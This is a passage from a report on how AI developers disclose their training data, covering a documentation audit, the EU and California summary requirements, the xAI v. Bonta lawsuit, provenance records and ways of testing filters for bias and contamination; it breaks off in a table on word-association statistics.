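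The index scores one model per company. In October 2026, Islam and Zaman asked whether documentation improves from one release to the next. They applied the index's 24 pre-training indicators to 41 entries from 17 families of language models, where an entry is a release or a group of variants that share a report. For 27 entries, the developers had released the weights but little else. The other 14 were reproducible, meaning that the developers had also released training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it. Islam and Zaman used ChatGPT for a first pass through the reports, model cards and repositories. Both then checked every score, though the second checker worked from the first's records. They credited older documentation to a newer model only where the developer had stated that it still applied.

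The reproducible entries met 16.07 of the 24 criteria on average, and the open-weight ones 5.19. The lowest reproducible score, 14, was above the highest open-weight score, 10. Islam and Zaman warn that the gap is partly built in, because the availability of code and data decides both the grouping and some of the points. Another part concerns customer data and licensed data. Four criteria on these account for about 3.7 of the 10.9 points between the groups, and reproducible projects most likely earned them by stating that they used no such data. The entries differ less on the matters that an auditor cares about:

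| Information disclosed | Open-weight entries (of 27) | Reproducible entries (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| All methods of processing the data | 10 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Share of each main language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each main domain, such as news or code | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the corpus | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap with tests | 0 | 0 |

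Developers of open-weight models readily disclose the size of their training data, the detail that helps an auditor least. No open-weight entry met the criterion on rebuilding the corpus, which comes from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) similarly reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe the definition requires. Those 16 evidently exclude Apertus, whose developers Mozilla praises for releasing everything.

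Anyone can download the reproducible corpora and count the languages, so the zero for languages among those entries is less alarming than it looks. Even a perfect score would not help the researcher with the dialect, because the criterion covers only languages that make up at least 1% of the data, and her dialect makes up one document in 8,000.

Across 24 comparisons of successive releases in ten model families, developers lost credit for 38 items and gained it for 28. Scores fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. For the first Llama, Meta named seven sources and the share of each. For Llama 2, it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it again described its processing in detail, but gave shares only for broad categories such as code and general knowledge. DeepSeek's successive entries scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3. An item counts as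 lost even if the procedure is unchanged and the developer does not mention it again. Two steps, from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and from the first Falcon models to Falcon 2, account for 13 of the losses. Without them, gains and losses are equal at 25 each. The audit is therefore better evidence that disclosure is not building up from release to release than that it is generally declining. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state with each release which earlier descriptions still apply, which would take very little effort.

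No entry met the criterion on test overlap, and neither did any of the 13 companies in the 2025 index. The criterion requires a developer to report, for every test on which it publishes a score, how much of that test appears in the training data and how it measured this. Meta came fairly close with Llama 3.1. It searched the corpus for eight-token sequences from the main tests and published the results, but it received no credit because it left some tests out. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that such partial reports can be useful. A reader can at least discount the scores on tests with high overlap. But even a developer that met the criterion in full would cover only the tests it had chosen to report, so the researcher's 500 questions would be covered only if they were among those tests.

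## Public summaries required by law in the European Union and California

Islam and Zaman's audit shows what developers disclose about their data when they are free to choose, but the European Union and California now require some disclosure. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of tasks, on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, to post a summary of their datasets on their websites. Both laws apply to free and paid models.

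### The European form

The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of a model's training content, following an official template. The European Commission published the template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), nine days before the requirement took effect. Providers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to complete the template.

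In the first part, the provider identifies the model and ticks one of three size ranges for each type of data. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a 10,000-fold range), and more than 10 trillion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are both in the top range, according to the online dataset *EU AI Act*. OpenAI ticked the same range for GPT-6 Astra, so the forms don't show which of these companies used the most text. The provider also gives the date of its latest data and describes the languages, focusing on the EU's official ones. It has to describe regional or demographic characteristics only if the information is readily available.

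The second part covers sources, and the required detail varies greatly from one kind to another.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link, and how it chose a part if it used only a part |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether this is text, images, audio or video |
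| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Its own crawling | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of website, and the largest domains |
| Its users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that produced it |
| Anything else, such as data that people labelled for it | A description in prose |

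A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used, so no provider has to name more than 33 text datasets. Because the rule is based on size, important datasets can go unnamed. A developer that divided its data as Ai2 did for Olmicro could leave out the names of every dataset from the carefully chosen mid-training stage, since together they make up about 2% of the total.

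The provider must rank the domains it crawled itself by how much content it took from each, and list the top 10%. If it took text from 20 million domains, it must list 2 million, and may supply the list as a downloadable file. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The ranking excludes pages from Common Crawl, because the form classes Common Crawl as a public dataset. A newspaper's articles can therefore be in a corpus without the newspaper appearing on any list of domains.

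For domains that are not on the list, the Commission recommends that providers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected content from a particular domain. This is a membership query about a website instead of a document. The researcher with the 500 test questions could use it if she had published them on her own site. A "yes" would mean that the questions may be in the corpus, but a "no" would not rule out copies scraped from other sites.

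In the third part, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removed illegal content. The instructions exclude "data selection practices", such as filtering to make the model more capable. This exclusion matters for bias audits because the developer in the running example could complete the form truthfully without mentioning the filter that removed most of its documents in the dialect. It would also report only the size of the filtered corpus.

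### Why the Commission stopped short of individual works

The European Commission gives two reasons for limiting the detail its form requires. First, the AI Act requires a summary, which its recitals describe as "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The Commission considers that a list of individual works would go beyond this. Second, to protect trade secrets, the form requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. It leaves out the exact mix of sources because that could reveal how providers curate data and train their models.

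It justifies the limited disclosure of licensed data on the ground that rights holders are parties to the licences and so already know about them. This reasoning works for a publisher that signed a contract, but less well for a writer whose publisher or collecting society signed on her behalf. It does not apply to a bias auditor, who is not a party to any licence.

The argument about the mix is harder to reconcile with the Commission's own aims. One aim is to let companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, so that they can respect the rights to non-discrimination and to linguistic diversity. They would need at least the share of each language to do this, but the template requires a prose description of the languages, which a provider can write without giving any numbers. The form is more useful to copyright holders, who mostly need to know whether a source is in the corpus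 and care less about its share.

### A slow start

Most large companies ignored the duty for the first few months. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral, a French developer, for releasing new models without a meaningful summary. In January 2026 three researchers searched for summaries and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss team behind Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. They also found an unlabelled Microsoft document that resembled the form.

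The number then grew quickly as the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries assessed and 20 missing five days after that date. By early December the lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries, according to its tracking page, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It listed another 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it could find none. Of these, 14 are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are IBM's. IBM has no summaries among the 80, although it was the only company to earn every point for data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

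The figure of 46 is an estimate because providers may use one summary for several models with identical content, and for a modified model they need to describe only the added data. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab concedes that this would be lawful if Sol were built on Luna and did not differ significantly from it. The estimate could also err in the other direction, since neither of the lab's lists includes the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, even though the lab had named both in August when it criticised Chinese providers for publishing almost no summaries.

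### How the lab grades a summary

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the template into seven sections and adds an eighth for the document as a whole, which covers such things as how easily a reader can find the document. It uses 242 small tests, such as whether the provider has given its name and whether it has given contact details.

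Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a summary's transparency, while accessibility and comprehension make up its usefulness. An evaluator gives 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient or absent, then multiplies the score by a weight that reflects the question's importance. The evaluator averages the results for each quality within a section, then across the section, then across all the sections that apply, and converts the totals into letter grades. Optional fields count toward the score, which rewards providers for disclosing more than the minimum. The evaluator excludes questions that do not apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data loses no points for leaving those fields empty.

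One person scored each of the first five summaries, and a second person reviewed the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreement, but this is weak evidence that the scores are reliable because the second person never scored a summary independently.

The design also makes it easier for developers with simple training data to score well. Apertus scored 100% for transparency on scraped data, private data and user data, largely because its developers could answer "no" in those sections without giving further detail. OpenAI has to account for all three. Some of the gap between the highest and lowest scores in this selection from the tracker therefore reflects what the developers trained on.

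| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

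### A good summary and some poor ones

The Apertus team filled in every field, marking the ones that did not apply, and lost a few points for adding irrelevant material. SpeakLeash earned lower grades for its Polish model Bielik, partly because it referred readers to other documents for its list of public datasets. But it used an optional comment field to explain that the data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, minority languages in Poland. Speakers of minority languages would look for this kind of detail, which became public only because SpeakLeash volunteered it.

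In its document on Phi-4, Microsoft answered the question about public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information" and left out the parts about user data. Blankvoort and colleagues graded the document because readers could easily take it for the official summary. The grade is a little harsh, since Microsoft had not called the document an official summary and Phi-4 dates from before August 2025.

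The leading labs avoid such obvious failures but lose marks for vagueness. The AI Accountability Lab quotes Anthropic's phrase "some data was collected up to" a given date, which leaves open whether other data was collected later. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, one of the two kinds of illegal content that the template names first. Mistral did not name its crawlers, and website owners need the names to block them.

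In August, most providers named Common Crawl without saying which release they had used, and none had listed the websites they scraped. The form explicitly requires that list, which the Commission had already cut to a tenth of the domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries did not show whether Reddit was a source. OpenAI also left out the websites when it published its summary for GPT-6 Astra, after enforcement had begun.

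Summaries are of little use if people cannot find them. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) suggests that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, should host all summaries on one portal with an online form. Fixed fields in the form would also make it harder to give answers that don't address the question.

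### The first requests from the AI Office

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the EU politics news outlet Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright. Virkkunen did not name them.

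A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order a provider to take specific measures. For a missing or inadequate summary, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are large enough to change behaviour, and the rush of summaries around August suggests that the prospect of enforcement had already done so. But judging by the companies that received requests first, a developer that had published a vague summary on time and answered the informal questions had less to fear in August than one that had published nothing.

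### California's twelve topics

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that the public in the state can use. It exempts systems used solely for security, operating aircraft, or national defence. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the twelve topics that a summary must address.

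The developer must give the datasets' sources or owners, explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and state the number (a range will do) and types of data points. It must also state whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate information about consumers. It must give the collection period and the dates when it first used the data, state whether it used synthetic data, and describe any cleaning or processing and its purpose.

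California goes further than the EU on that last point, since the EU's form omits quality filters. The developer in the running example would have to disclose that it had filtered its pages and why, but not how many it removed or in which language varieties. The researcher would learn only enough to ask about the filter. Neither law requires developers to disclose overlap between training data and tests.

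The California statute contains no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to an analysis for the state legislature, the statute would probably be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law. It also reports that the state's justice department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor the disclosures.

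The summaries that followed give little detail. OpenAI described all its systems together, so a reader cannot tell which data went into which model. It grouped the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and said collection began around 2018. xAI also named broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. In court it called its posting a "high-level, limited disclosure" that reveals no trade secrets. An illustrator checking whether Grok was trained on her drawings would find, at best, a type of source and a range of dates.

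### The case of xAI v. Bonta

xAI had already sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to block the law. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments.

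**Trade secrets as property.** xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are valuable because rivals do not know them. In its example, many developers take court decisions from the courts' own websites, but a developer that also uses a less obvious source has an advantage until competitors learn of it. xAI adds that it protects this information with confidentiality agreements and restricted access. Under Californian and federal law, valuable information that its owner keeps secret is a trade secret, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. The core of that property is the right to exclude others, which publication permanently ends. xAI concludes that California's law takes its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. As a fallback, it argues that the law unfairly interferes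 with investments it began in early 2023, before the bill was introduced.

California replies that the law calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Jesus Bernal, who heard the request, largely agreed. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods to be more sensitive than its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

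xAI's own posting is awkward for this argument. If the short statement satisfies the law, the company has lost nothing. Its real fear is that the state will one day call the statement inadequate, so the argument depends on how much detail "high-level" requires, which nobody has settled. xAI told the appeal court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. This is plausible for the name of an obscure archive and much less so for "public internet data".

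xAI argues that California's disclosure law unconstitutionally compels speech. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, including when they would have to state facts. Because the law dictates the content of its speech, xAI argues, it must survive strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass in American constitutional law. The company also accuses California of favouring a viewpoint, because a legislative analysis referred to helping to "identify and mitigate biases". xAI says the law would fail any test, since consumers learn more from measurements of a model's performance than from a description of its data.

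Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the outcome of a First Amendment challenge depends heavily on which test applies. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. For commercial speech, courts use the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary. The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, and most disclosure laws pass it.

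In a brief quoted by MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help people choose between products. Judge Bernal agreed that they were probably commercial speech, giving the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" against the state, but Bernal noted that it came from a trade union federation that supported the bill. He still chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on this point, though not a likelihood.

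xAI is right that few consumers will compare datasets. The judge's answer was that a law can serve the consumers who do, and journalists and researchers can read the summaries on behalf of everybody else. The weaker link for California is the quality of the information. A summary that names "public internet data" gives the patient in the judge's example nothing to decide with, and the state has to show that the law directly advances its aim.

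**Vagueness.** Due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands. xAI objects that the statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that a company cannot know whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long. The twelve topics are a minimum, so a company that covers all of them may still not comply. The statute also refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which is a larger set. The judge answered that the statute gives a precise list after the term "high-level summary", and that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. He left the difference between training and development for later in the case.

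The vagueness has harmed developers little so far because it lets them post a page of generalities. It could hurt them more if the state began to demand detail, but the state had not announced any plans to do so. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports that xAI complained that California had not properly informed the court and the company whether it intended to bring enforcement actions.

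Judge Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only on temporary relief, so the constitutional claims will stay open whatever it rules. The law remains in force in the meantime.

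The reasoning in xAI's lawsuit could matter more than the result. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that xAI's arguments would threaten other disclosure laws, including California's rules on AI safety frameworks and common financial and environmental reporting. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in favour of a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts, such as the sources of data, and not judgements, such as an assessment of bias. This still leaves room for bias audits, because the number of documents in a dialect before and after filtering is a fact that a law could require developers to report, and an auditor could use it to judge bias.

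### Who checks that a summary is true

Neither law provides for anyone to check a summary against the training data it describes. The AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checks on whether a provider used specific content. California's statute gives nobody a right to inspect the data. The AI Accountability Lab includes correctness among the six qualities it evaluates, but its evaluators see only public documents. They can catch a contradiction or a missing answer, but they would give full marks to a false answer that was complete and consistent.

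Some false statements would be discovered anyway. If a provider says its latest data is from June but the model can describe events in September without searching the web, the date is wrong. Copyright claimants sometimes win access to a corpus in court and could compare it with the summary. Employees know what went into the data, and the AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers. A developer therefore takes a real risk if it lies about a whole category of data, but very little if it leaves out a single dataset of test questions. Hidden contamination is nonetheless among the harms that AI researchers raised in support of the California law, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

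Supporters of the law often compare the summaries to food labels. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, that likens the disclosures to ingredient lists and nutrition facts. The comparison is a good legal argument because food labels are lawful even though they make companies print facts they might prefer to omit and few shoppers read all of them.

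The comparison with food labels fails when it comes to checking them. Anyone can buy a jar of sauce and have a laboratory measure the sugar, and a wrong label can be expensive for the maker. Nobody can recover the composition of a training corpus from the finished model, even when the weights are public. Country-of-origin labels on meat are a closer parallel. A steak carries no reliable trace of the farm, so inspectors depend on records kept by farmers, slaughterhouses and shops. An inspector of training data would need similar records, or a cryptographic proof that the summary matches the corpus, and neither law requires developers to produce them.

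## Provenance records

Inspectors could check a developer's summary against provenance records, which log where each piece of data came from, when and under what licence it was collected, and how it was then changed. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "provenance" for the origin of data and "lineage" for its later changes. Auditors need records that cover both.

A provenance record describes a single item, such as a web page, or a single source dataset, whereas a datasheet describes a whole dataset, mostly in prose. A program can sort and count millions of provenance records, so an auditor who has them can work out figures that the developer never thought to report. Content credentials are signed labels attached to an image or video. They show viewers which camera or program made it, but not whether anyone trained a model on it.

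### What a record contains

The developer in the running example might keep this record for one page in the minority dialect:

| Field | Entry | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The page's web address | Finding the page, or all pages from one site |
| Snapshot | CC-MAIN-2019-18, Common Crawl's release of April 2019 | Getting the same version, with its date |
| Licence | None found; the site's terms forbid copying | Checking permission |
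| Collector | Common Crawl | Knowing which crawler the site could have blocked |
| Transformations | Menus stripped; quality score 0.31, below the cut-off of 0.5; page dropped | Seeing which step removed the page |
| Fingerprint | A short code computed from the stripped text | Confirming that a rebuilt copy is identical |

The dialect researcher would benefit most from the record of transformations, provided the developer also keeps records for the pages it drops. At 300 bytes each, records for all six billion collected documents would take up 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

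### Auditing licences

Most public datasets come without such records, and the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and legal experts, tries to reconstruct them. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 post-training datasets in 44 popular collections. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence statement they could find and set aside those that covered only its code. They sorted the remaining licences by whether each allows commercial use, requires credit, and requires adaptations to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest.

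Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of the datasets, and the auditors cut that share to 31%. The licences it did list were often wrong. The auditors agreed with Hugging Face about 176 of the 462 datasets it showed as open to commercial use. They found no data licence for another 164, and non-commercial or academic-only terms for the other 122. Contributors had often mistaken a code licence for a data licence. The count of 122 depends partly on the auditors' disputed choice to treat OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competing models as a non-commercial licence.

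A dataset's licence can also be looser than the terms of its sources. Longpre, Singh and colleagues traced 3,916 datasets back to those terms through repositories, websites and papers (*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, 2024). Only 21% of text tokens were in datasets with a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% were in datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. Because one restricted source is enough for a whole dataset to be counted, the second figure probably overstates how much of the text is itself restricted.

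### Auditing permission to crawl

The Initiative has also measured how site owners' wishes changed. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2,000 largest web domains in each of three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, 3,950 in all after overlaps. It also covers 10,000 random domains from the ten million that all three corpora share. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to get monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. GPT-4o sorted the terms into categories. On samples of 100 sites checked by hand, it was right 89% of the time about crawling and AI, and 85% of the time about the type of licence.

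In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from domains that fully blocked at least one of the AI companies' or web archives' crawlers. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%, and among the largest domains it was 20–33%. Terms of service restricted more, about 43% of C4 (plus or minus 15 points). These figures are more than two years old, and they count a site as restricted even if it blocked only one company. On 4.5% of sites, owners had mistakenly blocked crawler names that Anthropic says it does not use, but not its real crawler.

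Whether a developer had permission to collect a page depends on the date. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a set of captioned images drawn from Common Crawl, and found Common Crawl's crawler named in 353,000 robots.txt files. Common Crawl obeys such files, so the owners most likely added the instructions after it had copied their pages. Without the crawl date, nobody can tell whether a developer ignored a refusal or collected the page before the owner refused.

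### An industry standard

Companies that buy and sell data have their own reasons for wanting provenance records, and the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large businesses, has written standards for such records. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the group studied 25 use cases and cut 53 candidate standards to eight. The eight cover a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy protections, date, type and method of generation, and its intended uses and restrictions. Labels under the standards apply to whole datasets, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Cybersecurity Dive reports that nineteen members, including American Express, Pfizer and Walmart, drew up version 1.0.0, which was published in July 2024. In 2025, a committee at the standards body OASIS Open, with chairs from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, took over development of the standards.

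IBM is the best-documented user of the standards. Montgomery (2024), its chief privacy and trust officer, writes that the company led early testing. CMS Critic reports that in IBM's case study the standards improved data quality and shortened the review that clears datasets for training. This evidence comes from a company that helped write the standards, but the claim is plausible because a reviewer with a completed label has less to look up. The labels would help an auditor less, because one that lists "web crawling" as the method of generation could cover two billion pages, and a company can fill in every field without showing the label to outsiders.

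### Rebuilding C4 from a pointer

An outsider can rebuild a web dataset without a record of every page if the developer names the crawl snapshot and publishes the filter. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) showed this with Google's C4 dataset in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Google had published scripts for recreating C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 release. Running them cost thousands of dollars, so the researchers put their rebuilt copies online.

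"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" describes three versions of the C4 dataset. The first contains every page in the Common Crawl snapshot that software identified as English, 1.1 billion documents. The second applies all the published filters except the list of "bad words", which leaves 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. The third also applies the word list and is C4 itself, with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.

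Comparing the second and third versions shows that the word list removed 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens, which is under 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues then grouped a random 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. To compare dialects, they used a statistical model built from 60 million tweets. The word list had removed 42% of the documents that the model classed as African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model will misjudge many web pages because it was built from tweets, but those errors are unlikely to explain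 so wide a gap. The researcher in the running example could make the same comparison for her dialect if she had the names of the snapshots, the filter's code, and a program that recognises the dialect.

Outsiders can also test filters on pages of their own choosing. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites from 24 Common Crawl releases to learn who had made the sites. They ran ten published filters on a random page from each site. One set of rules, written for the DeepMind model Gopher, removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% of those from legal sites. It removed 31% of English pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. The method only works if developers describe their filters precisely, and Lucy and colleagues found some descriptions too vague to reproduce the filters.

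### Where the trail ends

Rebuilding C4 worked because Common Crawl keeps its old releases. A dataset made of ordinary web links, such as the image dataset LAION, loses content as owners delete, sell or rewrite their sites. A fingerprint can show that a page has changed, but the old text can't be recovered from it. Archives have only some of the old pages. Dodge and colleagues found that the Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, had indexed about 65% of C4's addresses.

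Post-training datasets have a different weakness, because their builders merge and rewrite one another's work. For *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had software agents read the documentation of 83 influential datasets, then that of their sources, and so on, with people checking the doubtful cases. The search led to 430 datasets with 971 links between them. It also revealed contamination inherited from source datasets. Caco-1.3M, a dataset for mathematical reasoning, contains 38% of the questions in the olympiad-level test Omni-Math. Its builders did not list the test as a source, but they included two datasets that contained much of it.

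Tracing ancestry can reveal a link between two datasets even if somebody has reworded every question, which is an advantage over searching for matching text. But it finds only the sources that builders report, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. As a remedy, Mahari and colleagues propose a machine-readable "Data Provenance Card" for each dataset, so that anyone who merges two datasets can join their cards.

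A complete record of a private purchase may be of little use to outsiders. It can name the publisher, the contract and the date, but anyone who wants to see the text would have to buy it too, if the publisher will sell. For synthetic data, the record usually traces the text to a model and no further. In the *Bridging* audit, Longpre and colleagues found that 15% of synthetic text datasets listed their generator only as "ChatGPT", with no version. Even an exact version would identify a model whose own training data is secret, and that model may have memorised test questions and reproduced them in the synthetic data.

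### What dates can prove

Text collected before a test question was written cannot contain that question. An outsider who knows a corpus's collection dates can therefore rule out some contamination without seeing the corpus. Dolma's web pages, for example, date from May 2020 to June 2023, so they cannot contain questions written in 2024. If the text was collected after the test was written, contamination is possible, but the dates cannot show whether it happened.

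An early collection date shows that a web crawl is free of a test only if the test's contents are also new. Dodge and colleagues describe two ways for a test to enter a crawl. Somebody may upload the finished test, or its makers may have built it from pages already online. Collecting the crawl before the test was made rules out only the upload. In QNLI, a test in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the sentences come from Wikipedia. Dodge and colleagues found 53.6% of the sentences in C4, but only 1.8% of the questions. A crawl made before QNLI existed could still have contained many of those sentences.

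Collection dates can show that a model's training data did not include a test, if all the data was collected before the test was written. For a web page, the relevant date is that of the crawl, since an old address can hold new text. For the test, the safe date is when the questions were written, not when they were published, because the writer may have first tried them on a chatbot whose developer trains on users' conversations. This argument requires a last collection date for every source, including post-training data, which developers often gather months after the web pages.

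Dates are worth recording even where pointers fail. If a developer bought an archive or had a model write synthetic problems in March, that data cannot contain questions written in June. Dates give rivals almost nothing to copy, though outsiders still have to trust that they are true.

### Records and lawsuits

Developers have a reason to keep poor records. Mahari and colleagues write that the effort involved and growing scrutiny over copyright deter developers from acknowledging where their data came from. A complete log could identify possible plaintiffs and show that a developer knew a site's terms forbade copying, and American courts can award higher damages for wilful infringement. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer to break a disclosure law. The same reasoning applies more strongly to poor record-keeping, because nobody can make a developer hand over a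 log it never kept.

Keeping provenance records private protects a developer only partly, since a court can order it to hand them over. But poor records hide less than they seem to, because claimants who win access to the corpus can search it for their books whether or not the developer kept a log. A developer with poor records also cannot defend itself by showing that it held a licence or collected a page before the owner objected. Without source addresses, it cannot easily remove one publisher's work or do what the Apertus team did and apply later opt-outs to older crawls.

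These benefits are greatest for developers whose data is mostly lawful. A developer that knowingly used pirated books has little to gain from recording where it got them. Voluntary record-keeping will therefore probably spread first among companies like IBM, whose customers ask where the data came from, and last among the developers whose records outsiders most need. A legal duty to keep records, with access limited to regulators and courts, would remove the advantage of having none without requiring developers to publish their sources.

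## Statistical summaries and what they leak

A developer with provenance records can add them up and publish only the totals. The EU's size ranges and domain lists are a small step in this direction, and California's topics require even less. Much fuller tables would still fit on a memory stick, and nobody could read a page of the corpus in them.

The simplest tables give the share of the text that comes from each website, each language and each year. A table of topics, such as medicine and sport, takes more work because the developer has to run a classifier, whose mistakes end up in the table. The researcher in the running example would want language tables from before and after filtering, each with a row for her dialect. To learn how the corpus portrays people, she would also want to know how often the names of groups appear near particular words.

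### Measuring word associations

Raw counts of words that appear together are misleading, because common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks applied to word associations in 1990, corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here p(x) is the proportion of sentences that contain the word x, and p(x,y) is the proportion that contain both x and y. If the words occur independently, PMI is zero. Each additional point doubles how often they appear together relative to chance.

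Take an invented corpus of one billion sentences, 200,000 of which contain "engineer".

| Word | Sentences with the word | Expected with "engineer" | Actual with "engineer" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
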